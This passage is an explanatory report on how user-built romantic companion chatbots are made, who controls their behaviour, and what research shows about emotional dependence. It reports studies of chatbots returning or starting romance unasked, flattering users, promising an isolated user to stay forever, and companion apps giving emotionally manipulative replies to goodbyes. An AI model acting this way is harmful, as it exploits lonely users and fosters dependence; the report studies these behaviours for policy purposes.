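# Regulating romantic companion AI when users build the persona themselves

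## What is a user-built romantic companion, and how is one made?

A romantic companion AI is a chatbot that a person treats as a boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse. Some companies sell these companions ready-made, but many people make their own. They give a chatbot a name, describe how it should talk, and build up a shared history with it over weeks of conversation. A companion is user-built when its name, character and history come mainly from the user. People build them on dedicated apps such as Replika, on role-play services such as Character.AI, and on general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

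By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, and many of the year's bills targeted products that companies market for companionship. A partner that a user wrote on a general assistant doesn't fit that description well. No company designed the partner, although every reply relies on the work of one or more companies.

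### How a language model comes to hold a persona

Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The company that trains the model, called the model developer, does so in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to continue enormous quantities of existing text, such as books, news, code and forum threads. Much of that text has people in it, so predicting it well means learning how different people talk and behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, a model must track what each character wants and knows.

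In post-training, the developer formats text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjusts the model so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and less harmful. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, describe the Assistant that most users meet as one of many characters the model can produce, and say that post-training refines this character without changing its basic nature. They are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic's shorter version, *The persona selection model*, adds that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that models with more of it may be less persona-like.

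Some evidence from inside the models also supports this. *Persona vectors* are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found them within the first 0.22% of the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model, and found that post-training changed how the traits were expressed but did not erase them. The paper covered only four traits, but it suggests that training a model to be an assistant does not remove its other characters.

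Researchers use the word "persona" loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) usefully defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has one persona, because their values stay the same and the change in tone comes from the situation. A companion's persona is the character that the model consistently presents from one conversation to the next.

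Users usually bring out a persona by giving the model instructions. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) writes the model's behaviour as π_θ(y | x, c), the probability of a reply y given a user's question x and a set of instructions c, where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. A persona may rarely appear under the default instructions but appear strongly when c includes a request for it. Someone who builds a partner on a chatbot therefore does so entirely through the input text, without changing θ.

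On a consumer service, the text sent to the model has several authors. Each time the user sends a message, the service sends the model the full text, which begins with hidden instructions from the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, whether or not it trained the model. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, quotes one of Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4, which forbade the model to open a reply by praising the question. Next come custom instructions, which the user writes and the service includes in every conversation. Google's version, called Gems, lets a user describe a character in a sentence or two, such as Google's own example of a running coach who is "positive, upbeat and motivating". A user can describe a boyfriend in the same way.

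The next item is memory, which consists of facts and summaries from earlier conversations that the service feeds back to the model. Users can ask the service to save some of these, and it collects others without being asked. In an example from Meta that Berrick and Gray reproduce, a user turns down an omelette recipe because she is vegan, and the assistant saves that fact for later. By June 2025 ChatGPT was drawing on recent conversations as well as saved memories. The last item is the conversation so far, up to the limit of text that the model can take in at once. A companion that recalls an anniversary does so because the service included the date in the model's input. The model's parameters are the same for every user unless someone pays for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes them.

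These texts can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the order: OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then the user's. A small set of hard rules has no exceptions. The rest are defaults, and a user can change many of them, including tone and point of view. A user's description of a partner can therefore make ChatGPT tender or sarcastic, but it should not be able to override a hard rule. This may not always hold, because OpenAI describes the document as partly a target and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match it. The company also runs monitoring and enforcement outside the model. Any such limit, in the model or around it, is a guardrail.

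### Four routes to a partner

The operator of a **dedicated companion app** sets out to sell romance, or at least closeness. Replika is the best-known example. The user gets a single companion and customises it by choosing details such as a name, a look and some traits. The operator turns those choices into instructions and adds its own, which the user does not see.

On Character.AI, a user known as the character author can write a character for others to chat with. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The author must enter a name and a greeting, and can add a tagline, a description and a longer definition. The character is public unless the author changes the setting. A keyword filter screens the text, but not reliably. The researchers reported a character whose description called it a paedophile, and it was still there several months later.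 They collected 5,761,412 character descriptions by 337,863 authors. The median character had 796 message exchanges in a random sample, and about 28.8 million among the most popular characters. They also found that many users came more for intimate role-play resembling romantic fiction than for company.

**A partner on a general-purpose chatbot.** The user creates the partner, since nobody offers one. They either write it into the custom instructions or talk to the chatbot in a certain way until the persona develops through memory and habit. The company that runs the service has usually also trained the model.

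Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. A user can build a companion by running one of these models on a private computer and loading a text file with the character's name, description and perhaps some sample dialogue. The developer's training still shapes the replies, but the user is in effect the operator and can train the model further or replace it with a version that somebody else has altered.

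| Route | Model | Instructions | Memory | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Operator trains it or rents it from a developer | Operator writes the frame; user picks traits | Operator stores it; user can usually edit some | Operator can change or close the service; user can delete the companion |
| Published character | Operator | Operator writes the frame; author writes the character | Operator stores each user's chats | Operator can remove the character; author can usually withdraw it; user can leave |
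| General chatbot | Developer, usually also the operator | Operator writes hidden rules; user writes the persona | Operator stores it; user can usually view and clear it | Operator can retire the model or suspend the account; user can delete the persona |
| Persona file at home | User picks one that a developer has released | User | User's own disk | User alone |

An operator can also end a companion without changing the persona. If the operator replaces the underlying model, the companion's replies may change even though the user's text stays the same.

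### How many people do this

Surveys measure neighbouring things, and the answers swing with the wording.

The broadest data on adults come from a Pew Research Center poll of 5,119 Americans in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half use chatbots, 44% use ChatGPT and at most one in ten use Character.AI. Ten per cent ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Neither the emotional-support item nor the companionship item mentions romance. JCOTS gives 14% for the two uses together, apparently by adding the figures, which would double-count anyone who gave both answers.

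Elon University's May 2026 survey found that 27% of adult internet users are "AI companion users". Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) applies that label to anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. In the full results of *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) report that 9% of that group had used AI for "romantic chat", or about 2.4% of adult internet users. Within the group, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it, 16% had set its personality and 55% had not customised it in any such way. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54% and Character.AI for 1%. Those shares describe the whole group, not just the people in romances, so they suggest but do not prove that general chatbots are popular for romance.

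Two surveys of young adults give much higher figures. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, found that 15% of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulates a committed romantic partner. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that the sample was 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. The two institutes behind the study promote marriage. Willoughby and colleagues also cite a Gallup poll in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. EMARKETER's *Gen Z Adults Tend to Use AI for Productivity* (2026) dates that poll to January 2026 and gives its sample as 2,473. Age explains only a little of the gap. In Rainie and Husser's tables, 10% of companion users under 45 reported romantic chat, which implies near 4% of all internet users of that age. Differences in question wording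 and in who answered presumably explain the rest. On these figures, a few per cent of US adults have tried romance with a chatbot, and estimates for people in their twenties run from about 4% to 15%.

The figures for teenagers are less informative. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, but it gives no figure for romance. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 high-school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. Nearly one in five said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. Because this includes people the students knew, dozens of students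 at one school could have been referring to the same case.

Two other figures on teenagers also need careful reading. Common Sense Media, which advises families on media, polled 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025, and Kieserman and colleagues cite its estimate that 72% had used an "AI companion". Education Week (2025) notes that confusion over the term may have inflated the count. About a third of those users had turned to a companion for social interaction of any sort. Education Week (2026) reports that the child-safety organisation Thorn found 31% of minors had used chatbots or companions to talk or get advice about romantic feelings or relationships. That figure doesn't measure how many had romantic feelings for the chatbot itself.

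### Ana and Daniel

An invented case involves all four routes. Ana is 38 and subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot, which she uses for work emails. The company that runs it also trained the model. In January she begins talking to it in the evenings. She writes a paragraph of custom instructions saying that its name is Daniel, it restores old boats, it teases her, and it speaks to her as a partner of several years. The service's memory gradually stores her shift patterns, her sister's illness and the date she treats as their anniversary. Nobody at the company wrote any part of the persona. By April she talks to Daniel most nights.

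In May, Ana moves Daniel to a companion app. She asks the old chatbot for a summary of her history with Daniel and pastes it into the app's fields together with her instructions. The app's operator rents the model from another developer and adds hidden instructions, including one to keep conversations going. When Ana has not opened the app for a day, it sends her a message in Daniel's name.

In August she downloads an open-weight model and runs Daniel at home from a persona file. The conversations are stored on her own disk, so no company can read or stop them. She edits the file twice so that Daniel disagrees with her less.

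In October Ana publishes Daniel on a role-play service. She removes her name and any mention of her sister's illness, writes a greeting and leaves the character public. Within a month several thousand strangers have talked to it. Ana cannot see those conversations and does not know how old the strangers are. The service runs a different model from hers, and its Daniel answers the same opening line noticeably differently. The copy on her own computer still runs as before.

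## How much of the companion's behaviour comes from the user, and how much from the company?

Ana wrote one paragraph about Daniel, and a model that a company trained has written every reply since. People who say that users of general chatbots "build the persona themselves" often mean that those users should be responsible for it, since people are usually held responsible for what they control. Whether that is fair depends on how much of a companion's behaviour the user's text determines. The evidence comes from people in these relationships, who have described what they wrote and what they didn't, and from researchers who have changed the persona or the model separately and compared the results.

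### What users say they built

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of romantic partners on general-purpose chatbots. The researchers surveyed 43 people, interviewed 13, and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members. Nearly all the survey respondents (93%) had used ChatGPT for the relationship.

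None of the 13 interviewees had set out to find a romance. Three started with practical tasks such as job applications, and four with creative writing or role-play. In the survey, however, 23.3% of respondents said they began with the intention of starting a relationship. More named entertainment (65.1%) or emotional support (46.5%), and respondents could choose several answers.

Four interviewees shaped their companion's personality with custom prompts. Others preferred to "discover" the companion, letting a character emerge over months of conversation without directing it. Several described something in between, where steady conversation gradually moved the chatbot away from its default manner. One interviewee's companion was Claude with no added character.

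Even written instructions may not be the user's own work. One interviewee's companion wrote its own instructions, while other interviewees drafted theirs with the chatbot, usually after the personality had appeared in conversation. Some chatbots produced "memory documents", records of the relationship that the user saved and fed back later. A service's records would show all this as text from the user, although the model wrote much of it and the user only approved that part.

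The sample is small and self-selected. Lee and colleagues received 502 survey responses and kept 43 after removing spam and weak entries. They recruited mainly through companion communities, which are unlikely to include people who tried a chatbot romance and lost interest. Women made up 79% of the respondents. The study shows that some companions arise without a plan, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

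### Who makes the first romantic move

Four of the 13 interviewees said the chatbot declared the relationship first. It suddenly called them "wife" or "husband", or described itself as their boyfriend, and they took this as the beginning of the romance. The study had no chat logs to check these recollections against. A chatbot that writes "wife" may also be continuing a tone the user has set over several weeks. One interviewee thought the companion's flirting mirrored their own.

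Chat logs do exist for a different group, 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from these logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot did so within three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the human majority in 78% of checks.

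The 7.4 figure measures how a chatbot answers, so it doesn't show who starts. One of the 19 cases shows how hard that can be to decide. A user writing a screenplay grew attached to a recurring character and asked the chatbot to play it. The chatbot then wrote love letters, and the user fell in love with the chatbot. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking, so the rates may not apply to ordinary companion users.

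Some Character.AI users complained of romance they had not asked for. Kieserman and colleagues, whose study included 2,078 Reddit posts, quote one user whose character proposed marriage after a single compliment. Others said characters flirted during role-play about parents and children. However, complaints about too little sexual content were far more common.

The logs suggest that a chatbot readily returns affection once a user offers it, though I would not put much weight on the count of four. Users can stop offering affection, but companies control the training and hidden instructions that mostly determine how readily the chatbot returns it.

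### What character authors write

Kieserman and colleagues classified 2,468 Character.AI descriptions, of which 1,468 belonged to the most popular characters and 1,000 came from a random sample.

| What the description sets up | Most popular | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession | 18% | 9% |
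| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

"Intimate" here covers everything from a spouse to a secret crush. Where power was unequal, the character usually had more of it, for instance as the user's boss. A character that turns possessive may therefore be doing what its author asked for. But the study covers only what authors wrote, and does not show whether a violent description reliably produces a violent chatbot.

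Users disagreed about who was to blame for bad output. Some blamed the company, some blamed inexperienced authors, and others asked what the user had done to prompt it. Some authors took characters offline to rework them, while others added a disclaimer to the greeting saying they did not fully control the replies. Authors can change a character's description at any time but have little way of predicting the effect, and many had to work it out by trial and error.

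### What happened when only the model changed

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with little warning. Interviewees told Lee and colleagues that their companions had lost humour and spontaneity, changes they had not asked for. A few survey respondents preferred the new version, and one was glad that the companion no longer flattered so mindlessly.

The researchers also scored the words in each day's Reddit posts for pleasantness and for a sense of control, then compared the trends before and after the release. Pleasantness had been rising by 0.00017 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00033 a day. The sense of control also turned from a slight rise to a fall. There was little immediate jump. These are small movements, and the study had no comparison forum. It also drew on the forum's highest-scoring posts and its newest ones, so the later months may simply contain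 more everyday grumbling. The interviews are better evidence that the company can alter a companion on its own. (The harm that such changes do is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

Survey respondents rated themselves as the strongest influence on the relationship, followed by the companion and then the AI company, with online communities and social circles lower. The user's lead over the company was statistically significant, but the companion's was not. This ranking is hard to use for assigning responsibility because the companion isn't a separate party. Its influence comes from the model, the operator's instructions and the user's text, so some of the influence respondents credited to the companion belongs to the company.

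### Taking the persona away

Unlike interviews, an experiment can run the same scene with and without the persona. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 stories and six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They stopped each story partway through, gave every main character a detailed persona, and let the model continue from there. At each important choice, they ran the model again with only the character's name, location and memories.

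They describe the choice as a product of two factors:

π_M(a | c, h) ∝ q_c(a | h) · w_M(a | h)

Here a is an action, c is the persona and h is the story so far. The factor q_c measures how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w_M measures how readily the model M produces it regardless of the persona. If w_M is close to zero, even a forceful persona has little effect. The persona also changes nothing when the model would have produced the action anyway, even though the behaviour matches what the persona calls for.

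At about three quarters of the 2,824 choices analysed, the model without the persona already acted within the range that the persona allowed. At 7% to 18% of choices, depending on the model, the persona demonstrably changed how hard the character pushed. This is a lower bound, since the persona may also have mattered at some choices where the model acted the same with and without it.

When a model's default behaviour fell outside the persona's range, five models followed the persona in 54% to 68% of cases, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 36%. The default was more often too cautious than too forceful. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, and the two people are engaged two years later, but in all six models' versions she neither accepts nor refuses.

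The written persona still matters. When interviewed inside the story, characters kept their knowledge, relationships and traits, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. Without the persona, the character's identity faded as the story went on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona fixes who the character is and "the model sets how far the character will go". That division is plausible for companions, but their scale measures force, so two replies with the same score can differ completely in warmth, humour and voice, which are much of what a user like Ana writes.

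These models' caution is also hard to reconcile with chatbots that say they are someone's husband. The interviewees were mostly describing ChatGPT in 2025, while *ANIMASK* tested newer models and used fiction, where no real person was confiding in the model.

### What emotional conversation does to the default character

The persona vectors described earlier come from a method published in 2025 and explained in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The method starts from a plain description of a trait, collects two contrasting groups of responses, and subtracts the model's average internal activity in one group from its average in the other. The difference is a direction that a developer can monitor, strengthen or suppress. Researchers have done this for flattery, among other traits.

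In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from single traits to whole characters. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles and recorded the internal activity for each. They subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for the default Assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, runs from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to consultants and evaluators at the other. A model's position on it indicates how close the model is to its default character.

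Next they generated conversations of up to 15 turns in which another AI played the user, without giving the models a persona. The models stayed near the default when discussing coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one case a simulated user grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B, which was guarded at first but later claimed it had "never interacted with anyone like you before". In another, Qwen 3 32B promised an isolated user that it would stay forever, and did not suggest talking to anyone else.

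The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction). In that sense users steer the model, but a user who steers it by confiding a fear isn't really choosing its character.

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, and τ is a floor. The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how Assistant-like the activity is. If it falls below the floor, the formula adds back the shortfall; otherwise, the formula changes nothing. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to draw them out, and it did not lower scores on tests of ability. In the replayed emotional conversations, the capped model stayed supportive but encouraged contact with other people.

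Only someone who runs the model can apply such a cap, so a ChatGPT user has no equivalent. The evidence is also limited, because the three models were much less capable than frontier models and the users were simulated. Still, it shows that a companion-like character can appear when neither the user nor the company has written one, and that a company may be able to restrain it.

### Drift in two directions

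Researchers use "persona drift" for two kinds of change. A model can leave its default character, which Lu and colleagues measured, or it can lose an assigned character and slide back towards the default. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which instructions weakened within as few as eight rounds of conversation. One proposed reason is that the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text as the conversation grows. Ana's Daniel could drift either way, becoming more devoted than she asked for one evening and more like an ordinary assistant another.

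Newer measurements suggest that drift can occur even when the subject isn't emotional. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused a very long real coding session at several points and asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as their favourite programming language. Seventeen had moved at least 0.3 points away from the reserved assistant manner, on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the same models after meaningless filler of equal length. The change often appeared early and did not build up steadily.

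Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations were stable, but their conversations were much shorter than the sessions in *ContextEcho*, and their study measured models' internal activity instead of their answers. A companion's months-long chat history is closer in length to the *ContextEcho* sessions, though not in content.

One short inserted exchange brought most of the models back to their usual manner, and the control tests suggest that the interruption itself may cause much of this effect. Most of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed did something similar to bring a companion's character back after an update, repeating familiar phrases or shared memories. Some adjusted their instructions to keep the character stable when a guardrail changed its replies. Others carried their notes to another service, where one interviewee found that the companion said all the same things, "maybe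 a little less poetic". Users therefore contribute to the companion's behaviour through this upkeep, though the slightly less poetic style is presumably due to the model.

### What each party could have changed about Daniel

Ana gave Daniel his name, his boats and his teasing, and she could have rewritten them at any time. She also asked him to speak as a partner of several years, so if he calls her his wife in April, he is following her instructions. That would not be true if she had only asked for help with emails. The company could still have trained the model to answer such a request with less devotion, or to mention other people when Ana was upset. It could also have changed Daniel's manner overnight by replacing the model. Ana could have deleted the memories or stopped writing, but she could not have adjusted how strongly the model responded to her.

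Ana could not object to the companion app operator's instruction to keep conversations going, because she could not see it. Her persona text shaped the voice of the messages sent in Daniel's name, but did not affect whether the operator sent them. The developer that rented out the model could have set conditions on its use, but it did not write the instruction or send the messages.

When Ana runs the model at home, more of Daniel's behaviour comes from her. No company took part in her decision to make him disagree with her less. The developer's influence ended when it released the model. Before then, it could have trained the model to keep disagreeing at times even when told to do so less, although Ana could have trained that out or picked another model.

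Control is divided most widely when Daniel is published, because Ana, the operator and the strangers who talk to him all have some. Ana could have kept the character private or made him less intense. The operator chose the model, screened the description and decided who could open an account. Each stranger steers only their own conversation, which Ana cannot read. To find out how much of Daniel's behaviour comes from Ana's description, the operator could run the same conversations with and without it, as Zhang and colleagues did with their fictional characters.

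## What harm does emotional dependence do, and how good is the evidence?

The main harm at issue is emotional dependence, which means relying on a companion in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that damages other parts of their life. Large trials show that a warm chatbot makes people more attached to it within a month, but they haven't shown that many of those people become dependent. None of the trials recruited people in romantic relationships with companions they had built.

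### Dependence, attachment and heavy use

Ana talks to Daniel most nights, which is heavy use. If she misses him when a night shift keeps her away, she is attached to him. Neither makes her dependent. She would be dependent if she had tried to cut down and failed, and her sleep, work or time with her sister was suffering.

Research on gaming and internet use also distinguishes frequent use from problematic use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites a warning from before ChatGPT that frequent use is a problem only if the person has lost control of it or it disrupts their life. Studies of chatbots measure several related things, and a scale's name doesn't always match its contents.

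| Measure | What it asks about | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness when conversations end | Attachment |
| Emotional dependence scale | Distress when apart from the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it | Attachment, shading into dependence at high scores |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, trouble controlling use, lost sleep, neglected tasks, hiding use from others | Dependence |
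| Griffiths's six signs of behavioural addiction | Salience (the activity dominates thought), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict, relapse | Dependence, if several occur together |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Feeling alone or left out | A possible cause or consequence |

The emotional dependence scale is the hardest to interpret, because a person can score high on it by missing the chatbot badly while still sleeping, working and seeing friends. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale comes closest to measuring dependence as defined here. People who score high on it also tend to report depression and distress, but we can't tell from this which came first.

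### Two four-week trials

The best-known trial came from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

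Emotional dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who talked for longer each day ended the month more dependent (a regression coefficient of 0.10), slightly lonelier (0.03) and less sociable (−0.05), after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. But participants chose how long they talked, so we can't conclude that long conversations caused the loneliness, since a bad month could have led people both to talk longer and to feel lonelier.

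The randomised comparisons gave smaller and odder results. People assigned to personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent. Both voices produced lower dependence scores than text. However, the analysis adjusted for daily minutes of use, which the voices had increased, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort the comparison. Use was also light compared with an evening with a partner. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for under 28.

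In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used another question from the same trial, which asked whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the group assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed in the group assigned impersonal topics. Discussing personal topics therefore lowered emotional dependence scores but increased preference for AI as a confidant, which suggests that the two measures capture different things. People who say they prefer an AI may also still turn to their friends.

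From this and other evidence, Shi and colleagues argue that people often come to rely emotionally on a general chatbot without intending to, while using it for something else. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed fit this pattern, as none of them had set out to find a romance.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford ran a trial that varied the chatbot's warmth directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. They trained a direction like the persona vectors described earlier, this one for seeking a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest. They then shifted the model along that direction:

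h ← h + λv

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is the direction, and λ sets how strongly the direction is applied. At λ = −1 the model responds coldly and formally, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at +1, the highest setting the researchers used, it tries hardest to bond with the user.

A representative sample of 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The gap in attachment grew, however. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the warm versions and increased faster over the month. People who had used the warm versions also expressed more interest in future AI companionship.

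The researchers describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", an idea from addiction research. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person falls into this group for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of dependency formation, but that claim is stronger than their measurement supports. They define the group by trends in people's ratings, so someone could be included because they felt sadder in the fourth week, when the study was about to end. They acknowledge that the final week drove the rise in sadness. The ratings don't establish that anyone found the chatbot hard to give up.

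The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Comparison with a separate group, who had talked to the model only once, suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones had no effect, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to that group.

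Attachment peaked at a warmth level near λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues place the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already well towards the peak without anyone giving them a romantic persona.

A chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks, matters as well as its warmth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of sycophancy with 3,075 people. After three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people were less satisfied with their real social interactions and almost as likely to seek personal advice from AI as from close friends and family. When offered a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. Someone who writes their own companion can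 make that choice permanent. Ana partly did this when she twice edited Daniel to disagree with her less.

### What longer studies add

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the study, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general well-being did not change.

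This is good evidence that ordinary use of AI can displace some human contact, but weak evidence about companions, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The study also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which presumably excluded anyone who couldn't bear to lose an AI partner. In addition, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

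The year-long studies are observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to be more engaged with it a year later. Those who were more engaged then spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The standardised association between chatbot use and well-being through in-person contact was only about −0.02. The researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so someone who had withdrawn from friends for another reason would produce the same pattern. Only about a dozen people described the chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner.

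Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased that use tended to feel more isolated afterward. The second link appeared when isolation was measured with a single question but not on a broader measure of social connection, and the researchers urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, adds that fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

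Suh and colleagues are among the few who have measured problematic use itself after a long interval. In 2024, an earlier team asked some volunteers to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. Attachment rose, but dependence did not. A year later, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 people from that experiment. Those who had been more strongly motivated to use AI, for any reason, scored higher for problematic use. What they used it for explained more of this link than how often they used it, and managing feelings was the purpose that mattered.

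That result comes partly from overlap between the questions. The scale for problematic use includes turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it to manage feelings. The team also measured problematic use only at the end, so the results don't show who became dependent during the year and who already was.

The causal evidence is uneven. Randomized experiments show that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment and that giving up AI can slightly reduce loneliness. No trial has followed people from attachment to dependence and then to a lost job or a broken friendship. Small average effects don't rule out severe harm to a few people, and a monitored study of a few thousand adults would probably miss such rare cases.

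### Signs of addiction in Reddit posts

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared romance with other kinds of companionship in *Frictionless Love*. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums and used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between a person and a companion. The model then assigned each companion one of ten roles and checked for Griffiths's six signs of addiction. Friends accounted for 36% of exchanges, romantic partners for 31% and coaches for 13%.

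Mood modification, meaning use of the companion to change how one feels, appeared in 38% of exchanges with romantic partners. Disruption of daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), roles usually seen as practical. If that holds up in better data, a law singling out romantic companions would miss much of the problem.

But these percentages are not rates of addiction. One user sent a companion a photo of a burrito, and the reply left them blushing and distracted at work. The researchers count that as two signs of addiction, although many people with a new human partner would show the same signs. They also relabelled tolerance, the need for more of something to get the same effect, as "attachment to chatbot", which confuses closeness with escalating use. On a small sample, the model's labels for the signs matched human labels 80% of the time. About 62% of the posts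 came from Replika's forum, and people who post about their companions are presumably unusually happy or unusually troubled.

### When the user says goodbye

Some companions make it harder for users to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six companion apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply to each goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

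| App | Manipulative replies | What the researchers talked to |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Popular characters shown on screen |
| Talkie | 57% | Popular characters shown on screen |
| Replika | 31% | A new companion each time |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | Popular characters shown on screen |
| Chai | 13.5% | New conversations opened automatically |
| Flourish | 0% | New conversations opened automatically |

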